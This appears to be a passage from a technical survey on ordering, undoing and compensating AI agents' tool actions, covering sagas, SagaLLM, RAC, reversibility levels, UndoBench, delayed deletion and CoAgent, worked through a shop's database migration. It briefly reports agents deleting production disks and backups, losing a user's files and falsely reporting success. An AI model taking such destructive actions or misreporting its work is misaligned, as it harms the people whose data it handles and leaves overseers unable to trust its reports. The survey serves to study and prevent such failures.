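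On 104 data analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, and the coding agent Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. Discarding failed attempts contributed to the improvement. In one group of tasks, the agent's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could affect later steps. Sun and colleagues didn't test removing the confidence measure alone, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

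A guarantee is a condition that holds for every commit. For example, a program can refuse to commit until the new table contains every order in the old one. A confidence threshold only constrains the probabilities that a small model assigns to some text, so the code can meet it and still drop forty orders. For that reason, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) insist in *Tracking State Footprints* that guarantees come from a deterministic component, whatever the models do. Chang and Geng hold the same view.

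Sun and colleagues could reply that a database's guarantee also covers only the declared rules, and nobody can write a rule for whether an analysis answers the question the user had in mind. In such cases a validator that is often right is better than none, but its value depends on how often it accepts a wrong result, which somebody has to measure. "Filter" would be a more accurate word than "guarantee", and the shop shouldn't let such a filter decide alone whether to delete its old table.

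Other researchers use these terms more carefully. *VST* (2026), which concerns agents that search for trading signals, uses "atomic commit" for changes that one controller installs after four checks have passed. It explicitly doesn't claim that the system would survive a crash during installation, and it calls its rollback a best effort.

### What it costs to hold effects back

#### Long locks

A transaction often keeps other programs waiting while it is open. Gray described transactions that lived "for a second or two". *Position* (2026), which argues for better coordination among agents, lists durations of microseconds for a database transaction and seconds to minutes for a language model's output. A migration that locks the orders across three tool calls of ten seconds each would stop sales for half a minute, plus the time to copy the rows.

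Long transactions also interfere with each other. In a deadlock, two transactions each wait for something the other has locked. Gray cites an estimate that deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would make deadlocks sixteen times as frequent. In *CoAgent*'s tests, where agents competed for the same data, holding locks until the end of the task caused 0.81 deadlocks per run, and the agents finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one at a time. Letting them work freely and redo everything after a conflict was slower than working one at a time and used 83% more tokens.

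For the migration, a fused tool again avoids the wait for the model by migrating, checking, deleting and committing in a single call. The agent can't respond to surprises partway through, but the only response this plan needs is a rollback.

Gray proposed another approach for transactions that last for days, holding locks only while they make changes. Other programs can then see unfinished work, so undoing it must not erase what they have done since. Suppose an agent reserves three items from a stock of ten, and a customer then buys two. If the log records the reservation as "from 10 to 7", undoing it by restoring the old value would erase the sale. If the log records "minus 3", the system can add three back and get the correct stock of 8. Gray noted that nobody knew how far this technique would generalise, and it clearly doesn't extend to deleting a table.

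#### Agents that need a real reply

An agent sometimes needs the result of a call before it can continue, so a notice that the call is queued isn't enough. For example, an agent that books a flight may need the real arrival time to choose a hotel. Atomix therefore runs reservations immediately, so the airline sees them before the commit. *CoAgent* describes agents that repair a live server cluster. They must apply a change and observe its effect before deciding what to do next, and they have no spare copy of the cluster to try it on.

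Some plans can't commit if the system holds their messages. Suppose the shop's agent has to email customers about missing addresses and needs their replies to finish the migration. The system holds the email until the plan commits, which can't happen until the customers reply. Somebody has to split the plan into two transactions, with the email going out between them.

A queued call can also lead to a false report. If the agent tells the shop owner that it has informed the customers and the transaction then aborts, no customer has received a message. The agent should therefore also hold its final report until the transaction commits.

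#### Services that offer no transaction

Most services that agents use belong to other companies. Mraz and colleagues write that a change to such an outside system is reversible if the system can stage it first, and that otherwise someone has to compensate for it. They want services to let agents stage a change, validate it, and then confirm or withdraw it. A hosting company, for example, could accept a request to delete a disk, report which backups would disappear with it, and wait for a second request before deleting anything.

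Until services do this, an agent's plan often consists of several transactions that belong to different companies. Gray described this in 1981 using the example of a human travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels for a customer. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each booking commits separately at the airline, rental company or hotel. If the customer changes their mind, the travel agent can't roll back the flight and has to cancel it on the airline's terms.

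## Compensating actions that undo completed steps

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) uses compensating actions, like the travel agent's cancellation, for database jobs that take hours or days, too long for a single transaction. It proposes splitting each job into short transactions, each of which commits as soon as it finishes and has a compensating action prepared to undo it if a later one fails.

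### How a saga works

A saga consists of steps *T₁* to *Tₙ* and compensating actions *C₁* to *Cₙ₋₁*. The database system guarantees one of two sequences. Preferably, every step succeeds:

*T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tₙ*

If something goes wrong after step *j*, the system works its way back:

*T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C₂*, *C₁*

In one of their examples, a customer reserves seats on several flights and pauses to think after each. A single transaction would block other bookings on those flights during these pauses. A saga releases each flight as soon as it has reserved the seat. If it has to stop after three of five reservations, the system cancels the third, then the second, then the first. The failed step needs no compensation because it was its own transaction, and the database has already rolled it back.

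Undoing a plan has wrong-order hazards of its own. Compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. Suppose the shop's live check finds forty orders missing, and the agent sets out to undo its work. It first compensates for the migration by switching the website back to the old table, then compensates for the backup by deleting the backup file. If the agent deleted the backup first and the switch then went wrong, the shop would have a broken database and no backup.

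When two steps don't depend on each other, such as hotel bookings in two cities, an agent can cancel them in either order. Garcia-Molina and Salem's "Sagas" allows for this in sagas with parallel branches. The system undoes each branch separately, in reverse order, and then undoes the steps that came before the branches split.

The compensating actions stop at *Cₙ₋₁* because nothing can fail after the last step has succeeded. If a plan has one irreversible step, that step should therefore come last, as the email to customers does in the migration.

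A saga can also recover by going forward, resuming from a saved position and running the missing steps. This needs no compensating actions and suits jobs that will eventually succeed, such as calculating the interest on every account in a bank. If the shop's email fails to send after a successful migration, the agent should try sending it again rather than undo the migration.

### Why compensation is not rollback

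A rollback has to happen before the commit, but compensation happens afterward, when others may have seen the effect and acted on it. So to cancel a seat, the airline's system has to subtract one from the current number of reservations instead of restoring the old number.

A rollback leaves the data as if the step had never happened, but a compensating action can leave lasting effects. When a flight is refunded, the bank statement shows both the charge and the refund, and the airline may have kept a fee. Someone who found the flight full in the meantime may have travelled with another airline. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* places both methods on a spectrum, from traditional undo to steps written for a particular application.

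A rollback needs only the database's log, whereas compensation needs a working program. Garcia-Molina and Salem worried about crashes that destroy this program halfway through a saga. One of their solutions is to have the first step store the code for all later steps and compensations in the database.

### SagaLLM: sagas for language models

The programmer of an ordinary saga knows its steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so something has to match each step with a compensation during the run and save the details needed to carry out the compensation.

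*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. In its main example, a model plans a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne for at most $5,000. Once the traveller approves the plan, agents make five bookings: the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home. Each booking has a matching cancellation. If the flight home is sold out, the software cancels earlier bookings as needed, and the model replans the affected part of the trip.

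Language models lose track of details in long conversations, so SagaLLM stores those details outside the model. They include confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines, the inputs and results of each step, and a graph of which bookings depend on which. Separate agents, each reading only a short text, check the plan against its constraints.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models on four scheduling problems. In one, three friends are on their way to a wedding when, at 1:00 p.m., an accident triples travel times to and from Boston's airport. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had the driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although in the original schedule he had already picked up his passengers there and left at 12:50. Claude 3.7 noted the accident but didn't increase the travel time. OpenAI's o1 produced a workable schedule, but Chang and Geng considered it too coarse. They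 report that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, by keeping a record of what had already happened and working out how much of the drive remained.

The experiments produced only written timetables. No agent booked or cancelled anything, so they provide no evidence on whether SagaLLM's cancellations would work. Chang and Geng discuss individual schedules without reporting success rates. The experiments do show that a model can forget completed steps, which would also prevent compensation, because an agent that has forgotten a booking won't cancel it.

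### Robust Agent Compensation: undoing steps from a log

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that SagaLLM relies on prompts where mistakes do the most damage. A language model writes the code that carries out the plan, and it finds the compensating call for each tool and the inputs for that call. It can get any of these wrong. For instance, it could try to cancel a flight with the hotel's confirmation number.

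RAC puts software between the agent and its tools that writes every call to a permanent log. When a call fails, the software goes through up to three stages:

1. It retries the call if the error seems temporary.
2. It asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
3. It goes backward through the log, looks up the compensating tool for each completed call, takes the inputs from the recorded data and runs it.

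The software then adds a report of what it has undone to the agent's text, and the agent carries on from there.

The developer can specify in RAC which tool undoes which, or the maker of a tool can state this in its MCP description, for example that `cancel_flight` is the compensation for `book_flight`. If neither has done so, RAC queries a language model. In most of the experiments, RAC used this last option, so it relied on a model for two of the three tasks that Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM for giving to a model.

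Their most relevant tests involve failures that the prompt doesn't mention. The table gives the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| The same, but the machines never recover | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
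| Book three flights, of which the third always fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best overall but had trouble with the flight task, which most clearly requires a saga because the agent has to cancel two completed bookings. RAC managed this in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucinations, but three runs are too few to be sure. Still, the result suggests that a log and a fixed procedure don't make undo reliable if a language model supplies part of the information.

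On customer service tasks for a phone company, SagaLLM and RAC both succeeded at least 99% of the time, but handing the customer to a human counted as success if nothing was left half done. RAC completed 99% of the tasks, while SagaLLM completed 2%. SagaLLM could also undo far more than necessary. With machines that never recover and without the usual limits, it went through ten rounds of replanning and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

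These figures are for a reconstruction of SagaLLM. The published code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it, and its authors didn't reply to them, so Perera's team repaired the code using the paper as a guide.

RAC also assumes that a call had no side effects if it finds no compensating tool for it, which is a weakness when steps run in the wrong order. Perera and colleagues explain that a command to print a line has no opposite and needs none, so raising an error each time would disrupt normal work. But sending an email has no opposite either, so if the shop's agent emailed the customers too early and RAC then undid the migration, RAC would treat the email as harmless. Atomix would have held the email until the commit.

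### Can undo make a wrong order harmless?

An agent can rely on undoing steps taken in the wrong order only if somebody notices the mistake, a compensating action exists, the information that action needs has survived, the action succeeds, and nobody has acted on the original step's effect in the meantime. The wrong order can itself break several of these conditions.

RAC starts undoing steps when a tool returns an error or when a check the developer wrote as a prompt finds a fault. A premature deletion returns a success message, so if the agent deletes the old table before the live check, nothing triggers an undo until that check runs. If the agent never runs it, the shop may learn of the forty missing orders from a customer's complaint.

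Compensating actions can also expire, so a late check may reveal a fault only after the step can no longer be undone. Hotels stop accepting free cancellations after a deadline, and Railway keeps a deleted disk for only 48 hours.

### Which actions have an undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sorts agents' actions into five levels. The last column applies these levels to the shop.

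| Level | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act | Checking the live result |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent may write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Deleting the old table when a complete, verified copy exists |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Migrating the live database while the old table still exists |
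| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Deleting a disk that only the hosting company's staff can restore |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without a person's authorisation | Emailing the customers |

An action's level can depend on what came before it. For example, deleting the old table is R1 after a complete backup and R4 without one.

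With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They rated 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they rated more than half (115) as irreversible and only 49 as restorable or compensable. These draft ratings are deliberately cautious, since each tool is rated by its broadest effect unless a rule covers a narrower use.

The registry's ratings of how hard each tool's actions are to undo are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two undecided. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry listed as restorable, and the review confirmed one. Many differences came from assumptions about who might already have seen a change or who could reverse it.

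One co-author's AI-assisted review shows that the label "restorable" depends on assumptions about which two careful readings can differ. An agent judging for itself mid-task faces the same difficulty. The review can't show how often independent experts would agree.

MCP's existing hints can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they can't indicate that one tool compensates for another. The annotation proposed for RAC would indicate this relationship.

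For actions that can't be undone exactly, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest substitutes. A second letter can explain that the first was a mistake, and a message to the bank can stop a cheque. They concede that a program may have no way to undo firing a missile.

### Saving what the undo will need

If the shop's agent makes its first backup only after deleting the old table, the compensating action has nothing to restore. This is the main reason undo can't replace ordering rules, though it can relax some of them. With a complete backup, if the agent deletes the table before the live check, the shop loses time rather than orders. But the agent must still save the data the undo will need before making the change, which is itself an ordering rule. Some tools save this data automatically, and otherwise the plan needs a step for it.

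Waghmare and Sufi build this rule into their levels. An agent's operator can have a risky change treated as restorable only if the software confirms, before the call, that it has saved the earlier state. In their file tests, the software withheld the edit whenever saving failed.

In one test, a database tool committed each change before returning. A later rollback command had no effect because no transaction was open. When the test software had saved the old value before the change, a second update could restore it.

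Undoing a step can restore lost information or fail to, depending on details that plans leave out. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain form, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

### When a compensating action fails

Even a well-prepared compensating action can fail, and a saga may need several. Suppose the agent has to cancel all five bookings of the trip to Germany, and each cancellation succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all five succeed is

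0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About one time in ten, the traveller keeps paying for at least one booking. If the failures are not independent, for instance because all the cancellations go through the same website, the probability that every cancellation succeeds is between 90% and 98%.

Retrying helps if the fault is temporary. If each cancellation gets one more attempt with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 99.8%. Retrying doesn't help if the compensating action has a bug, because the next attempt will probably hit the same bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe the system as stuck in this case, since it can neither finish the saga nor undo it. They suggest preparing a second version of the compensation that works differently, or calling a programmer. The programmer can take some time because a waiting saga holds no locks, but other people continue to see the half-undone result.

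Retrying can also do damage, because a step may succeed even though its confirmation gets lost and the agent sees an error. If the agent repeats a payment, for example, the customer may pay twice. If it starts to undo its plan instead, its list of completed steps may leave this one out.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with lost confirmations. Their twelve test workflows include renewing a subscription, transferring money and calling out an engineer. They ran each workflow in pairs from the same starting point, once undisturbed and once with the confirmation of a successful change withheld. They measured recovery only in pairs where the undisturbed run had succeeded, so that agents that couldn't do the task weren't counted as failing to recover.

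Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of the undisturbed runs. In the disturbed runs, the simplest method was software that resent any call that had returned an error. With this method, the agents recovered only 21% of the runs they could otherwise complete, and 58% of all disturbed runs left a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. Two small Llama models recovered more often, in 43% of cases. A more capable model therefore gave no protection, understandably, since the software did the resending.

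When the call failed before changing anything, the same method recovered in 78% of cases and caused no duplicates in the runs that the agents could otherwise complete. Retrying is therefore safe if the call changed nothing, but harmful if the change took effect and only the confirmation was lost. Because the agent may get a connection error either way, it should check whether the change took effect before retrying. On four of the workflows, this kind of check raised recovery after a lost confirmation from 43% to 75%.

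Some services offer no way to check whether a call took effect. In a separate test with the Llama models, the software didn't repeat the call in such cases. This was always right, because the change had always taken effect. With a real payment, somebody may have to ask the bank. Servers can also be built to recognise and ignore repeated requests. When Sah and colleagues added this to all twelve workflows, recovery with the two commercial models rose to 97%, with no duplicates.

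Failures in the middle of a change were the hardest to recover from. On the four workflows where the researchers could simulate them, resending never led to a recovery, and checking first led to one in only 26% of cases. All of those recoveries came from a single workflow, where the agent found that the new servers were already running and could go straight on to redirecting traffic. In another workflow, an interrupted Git command had left behind a lock file, which made the next command fail. Besides checking, the agent needs a tool that can repair what it finds.

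Compensating actions have the same problem, since a resent refund can pay the customer twice. UndoBench has a category for faults during compensation, but Sah and colleagues haven't tested it yet. RAC looks vulnerable to these faults because its pseudocode retries after a temporary error without first checking whether the call took effect.

### When others have built on the mistake

Suppose the shop discovers the forty missing orders at five in the afternoon, six hours after the migration. By then, customers have placed sixty new orders, all in the new table. If the agent switches back to the old table and drops the new one, it recovers the forty missing orders but destroys the sixty new ones. Restoring the whole database from the morning's backup would have the same effect.

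Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this kind of loss in small experiments. An agent's tool edited a text file, a second writer then changed another part of it, and the researchers tried three ways to undo the first edit:

| Method | Later change in another paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved file | Destroys the later work | Destroys the later work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
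| Compare the versions and remove only the agent's edit | Removes the edit and keeps the later work | Leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. Restoring a saved file works like a rollback, except that others may have changed the file in the meantime. The two cautious methods protect that later work, but when they leave the file alone, the agent's mistake remains until a person corrects it.

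In a database experiment, a tool created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Dropping the table, the obvious way to undo its creation, also erased the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent began, so a test that compares only the first and last states would have counted this as a perfect undo. A proper test also has to check whether later work is still there.

In one case, an agent made a Git commit, and a colleague then made another on top of it. The standard command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

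The researchers built these situations on purpose, with artificial files and one writer at a time. The results show that an ordinary undo can destroy somebody's work, but they don't measure how often this happens.

In the shop's case, the agent should copy the forty missing orders from the old table into the new one and leave the sixty new orders alone, rather than undo any completed steps. It can do this only because it hasn't yet deleted the old table.

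An agent can also reduce the chance that others build on unfinished work. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a saga that withdraws money from one account in its first step and deposits it in another in its third. An auditor who checks between those steps will find money missing. They recommend recording the amount in the database as money in transit, where the auditor's program can find it. The shop could likewise mark its new table as provisional until the live check succeeds, so that the accounts department doesn't use it for the monthly report.

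If the agent emails customers too early that the change is complete, some may delete their own copies of old invoices. Those customers won't see a mark in the database, so the agent has to correct the mistake with a second email, which won't restore the copies they deleted.

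## Changing the steps when reordering is not enough

If an agent can't undo a step, such as sending an email, it can do that step last, but this works less well when a plan has several such steps. Database researchers studied this problem in the early 1990s for transactions that run across several independent databases, where no central program can make all the databases commit together.

### The pivot rule

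Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, built such transactions from parts that the system can either compensate or retry. This avoids the blocking that two-phase commit can cause. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001), in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, credit them with identifying a class of transactions with three kinds of step:

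- A **compensatable** step has a compensating action, such as paying the money back after a withdrawal.
- A **retriable** step is certain to succeed if the system repeats it often enough. A deposit is retriable because bank accounts usually have no upper limit.
- A **pivot** is neither. If an agent buys a non-refundable plane ticket, the airline won't take it back, and if the purchase fails, there may never be another seat.

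The pivot rule puts the compensatable steps first, then at most one pivot, then only retriable steps. If the pivot or any step before it fails, the system undoes the completed steps. Once the pivot has succeeded, the system can always finish. With two pivots, the second might fail after the first has succeeded, and the system could then neither go back nor finish.

Under this rule, even the withdrawal and deposit in a bank transfer have to happen in that order. If the bank made the deposit first and then found the payer's account empty, it would have to reclaim the money from someone who might already have spent it.

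The shop's migration fits the rule as follows:

| Step | Can the agent undo it? | Is it sure to succeed if repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Back up, verify, test | Yes, by deleting the files and copies | No, the backup may be damaged or the test may fail |
| 4. Migrate the live database | Yes, while the old table exists | No |
| 5. Check the live result | There is nothing to undo | No, missing orders stay missing |
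| 6. Delete the old table | No | Yes |
| 7. Email customers | No | Nearly, apart from a few dead addresses |

The first five steps therefore belong before the last two. This puts the live check before both the deletion and the email without anyone writing those two ordering rules. But the pivot rule doesn't constrain the order within each group, so it permits 5! × 2! = 240 orders, only six of which are safe. Someone still has to know, for example, that the test must come before the live migration.

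### Plans with no safe order

Suppose the shop's agent arranges an evening delivery for a large order. It pays a courier a fee and texts the customer to ask them to be at home. The payment is a pivot, because the bank may refuse it and the courier won't refund it. If the text is sure to arrive eventually, the pivot rule puts the payment before the text.

But the customer's phone number may be out of date, which makes the message a second pivot. If the agent pays first and the message then fails, the courier may drive to an empty house. If it sends the message first and the bank then refuses the payment, the customer wastes an evening waiting at home, which a correction can't undo.

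*Atomicity and Isolation for Transactional Processes* (Schuldt, Alonso and colleagues, 2002) describes ways to change the steps in such cases. One is to split the payment. The agent can first have the bank reserve the fee, which guarantees that a later transfer will go through. It then sends the message, waits for the customer's answer, and collects the fee last. If no answer comes, it releases the reservation. The message is now the only pivot. The bank must offer binding reservations, and the shop can't use the money while it is reserved.

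Another way is to prepare a fallback. Schuldt and colleagues allow several pivots in a row if each is followed by at least one path made up only of retriable steps. For instance, if the message fails after the payment, the courier could leave the parcel at a collection point. The shop can then always finish the plan, but the customer may get a worse result than they wanted. Alternative steps come from earlier work on flexible transactions by Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues, which relies on the fact that more than one database can often do the same job.

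When two parties each want the other to go first, a third party can coordinate the exchange. In Schuldt and colleagues' example, merchants send a customer encrypted digital goods, which are useless without a key. A payment coordinator collects the keys and has the bank lock the money. The coordinator then gives the customer the keys, and the bank transfers the money. Everyone has to trust the coordinator, and if the keys can't be delivered, the customer may still have to pay a small service fee.

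Some plans have no safe order because the test requires the step it should precede. In another of Schuldt and colleagues' examples, a factory must not produce parts until their design has passed its test, because nobody can unmake the parts. The factory can run that test first. But if the shop has rebuilt its checkout page, tests on a copy can't reproduce every phone, browser and bank that real customers use, so part of the test has to happen after the release.

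In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that no planner, however good, can avoid the damage from an irreversible step that turns out to be wrong. In their view, the only way to reduce such damage is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps. This follows from their definition of irreversible, so it is mainly a reason to look at the tools. They also propose measuring the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or can be undone exactly. Three of the six tools used by the shop's agent qualify (`back_up`, `restore_backup` and `check_result`), so its share is 0.5. Making deletions reversible would raise the share to 4/6, or about 0.67. The measure is crude because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool and how much damage each can do.

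### Delayed deletion, and what Railway changed

Delayed deletion splits an irreversible step into a deletion that people can cancel and a permanent one that follows later. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how the hosting company does this for disks deleted through its dashboard:

1. The software checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the account has one set up.
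2. It marks the disk for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators.
3. It waits for someone to cancel. If someone does, it removes the mark and restores the disk.
4. If nobody cancels, it detaches the programs that use the disk and destroys the data.

In the simplified code that Abdelwahab prints, a request that lacks the user's name or the instruction to delay causes immediate deletion. Delaying whenever information is missing would be safer. The PocketOS agent's request also skipped the delay, because it used an older route through the API.

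With delayed deletion, the shop's agent has to run the live check before the retention period ends, rather than before it deletes the old table. If it deletes the table on Tuesday morning, it has until Thursday morning to run the check, although it may have to restore the table first so that the check can read it.

The delay has drawbacks. An agent that deletes a table because the disk is full frees no space for two days. If the shop has promised to erase records by a certain date, it has to start earlier. Somebody also has to notice a mistaken deletion in time. If an agent deletes a disk at six on Friday evening, the data is gone by six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Even if somebody cancels the deletion in time, customers may already have been unable to use the site for hours.

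After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and, according to Abdelwahab, began delaying the deletion of backups. It plans to show more clearly during setup how much access each token gives. It also wants agents to use its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that these tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, since an agent can still use permitted tools in the wrong order.

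Railway's delay covers disks, but the shop's agent deletes a table inside a database. A customer who had deleted a group of tables with a database command asked for the same recovery PocketOS got, in a Railway forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that the two cases were very different because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole disk.

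The shop can build its own delay by having its `delete_table` tool rename the old table and a scheduled job delete it a week later. Renaming also means that the colleague's forgotten script gets an error when it next tries to write to `orders_old`, so the shop learns about the script while the data still exists.

Since September 2026, customers have also been able to use Railway's command line to restore a PostgreSQL database to an earlier moment, such as 30 minutes ago. According to Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), the restored copy runs as a separate service and leaves the current database unchanged. The shop could copy its forty missing orders from there, even if it no longer had the old table. Order still matters, because this works only if Railway was already archiving the database's changes before the mistake.

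### Adding the new form before removing the old

Splitting the live migration into copying the rows and switching the website left no safe order. Engineers often avoid this problem by keeping both forms of the data for a while:

1. Create the new table and leave the old one in use.
2. Have the database write every new or changed order to both tables.
3. Copy the older orders into the new table.
4. Compare the two tables.
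5. Switch the website to the new table, but keep writing to both.
6. After some days without problems, stop writing to the old table and delete it.

Purchases made during the copying now reach both tables, so nobody has to pause sales. If the agent discovers a fault after switching the website but before step 6, the shop can switch back and keep both the old orders and the new ones.

The double writing should happen in the database itself. If only the website's code writes to both tables, the colleague's script will still add phone orders only to the old one.

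This method replaces one dangerous step with several smaller ones, which must also run in the right order. Writing to both tables must start before the copying, or the new table will miss the orders that arrive in between. The copying must not overwrite an order that a customer has changed in the meantime. Each purchase also takes two writes, and the shop has to maintain both tables for days or weeks. It may then never carry out step 6, leaving customers' addresses in a table that nobody maintains.

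Sometimes the old table can't hold all the new data. If the new table allows two delivery addresses per order and the old table allows only one, the old table stops being a complete fallback as soon as a customer enters a second address.

### Releasing to a small share of users

Part of the new checkout page's test needs real customers, but not all of them. Suppose the shop handles 1 million requests a day, spread evenly. If the agent releases the page to everyone and a fault is found after an hour, about 41,700 requests will have gone through the faulty page. Releasing it to only 1% of users would reduce that to about 417.

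A smaller release also finds fewer faults. If a fault affects a share *f* of requests, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of *n* requests reveals it is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Release for one hour | Requests exposed | Chance of meeting a fault that affects 1 in 100 | Chance of meeting a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1% of users | 417 | 98% | 4% |
| To everyone | 41,700 | Almost 100% | 98% |

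An hour at 1% is therefore likely to reveal common faults but not rare ones. To have a 98% chance of seeing the rare fault, the shop would have to keep the page at 1% for about 100 hours, or just over four days, while running and watching both versions of the page.

Releasing the page before testing is complete is reasonable if the agent has already run every test that a copy allows, a failure would do only minor harm that the shop can repair, and someone can quickly withdraw the page. For example, a customer who has to try again after an error message loses about a minute. The agent still has to follow an ordering rule, but a less risky one, which is to wait until the trial has gone well before releasing the page fully.

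The 1% limits how many requests reach the new version, but not how much damage each can do. If the page has a bug that corrupts the shared orders table, a single request could harm every customer. For the same reason, the shop can't migrate its live database for only 1% of users unless it first separates their data from everyone else's.

A trial can also test the wrong version of a program. *CoAgent* describes an experiment in which two agents worked on the same group of servers. One was replacing every copy it found of a faulty version of a program. The other was preparing a trial release, known as a canary, by copying the version then in use. It copied the faulty version just before the repair, and the first agent missed the canary because it had listed the programs to fix before the canary existed. Both agents reported success, and nothing raised an alarm because no users had been sent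 to the canary yet. Immediately before the first customers reach a trial release, the shop should check which version it contains.

### CoAgent: saving, acting and reversing in one tool

The software that *CoAgent* (June 2026) describes is meant to prevent such conflicts between agents. It also builds a safe order into the tools themselves. Every tool that changes something reversible has three parts:

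- **Prepare** saves what the undo will need. Before a command that deletes a database, it saves the structure and all the rows.
- **Exec** makes the change.
- **Reverse** is a ready-made script that restores the earlier state.

If the shop's `delete_table` worked this way, the agent couldn't delete first and back up later, because a single call would always save a copy and then delete the table. The copy would include the twelve phone orders that arrived after the morning's backup, but it would miss any that arrived between the save and the deletion.

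The software runs the reversal, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to undo its own mistake. This helps because, as Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, an agent that is wrong about the state of the system may do more damage when it tries to repair it. When the Gemini CLI user asked the agent to restore his files, it kept looking for them in a folder that had never existed.

Having an undo command can help an agent restore an earlier state. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent system that can reverse its own recorded actions. It restored the earlier state in four of six trials, while two comparison agents without such a command did so in none of eight. The trials were few and weren't matched.

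Saving everything first takes time and space, which matters if a table is very large. The saved copy must also be somewhere the deletion can't reach, unlike the PocketOS backups. CoAgent erases the copy when the agent's session commits, so the live check still has to come before the commit.

The researchers tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials each. When two agents worked at the same time without coordination, 13% of the trials ended correctly. With CoAgent, the rate was about 5% below that of agents working one after the other, but the work went 1.4 times as fast and used 15% more tokens. In the five trials that account for the gap, an agent received notice of a relevant change but judged it irrelevant.

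In another test, one agent worked through 71 server maintenance tasks while a second agent built tools for it on request. The second agent built 25 tools and found a way to reverse each of the 12 that changed something. The first agent completed 63 tasks with these tools, while an agent that typed its own commands completed 45. The paper attributes the gain to the hints the agent got from the list of tools about what to investigate, so the result is little evidence that reversals help. Neither test gave a single agent a plan with its steps in the wrong order.

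Some tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be undone. CoAgent ranks the agents when they start and blocks an agent's calls to these tools until every agent ranked before it has committed, so those agents can no longer change something that would make the email wrong. But this protects an agent only from changes made by other agents. The shop's migration agent works alone, so CoAgent would let it email the customers before running its own live check. The shop would still need an ordering rule for the email, or software that holds the email until the migration commits.
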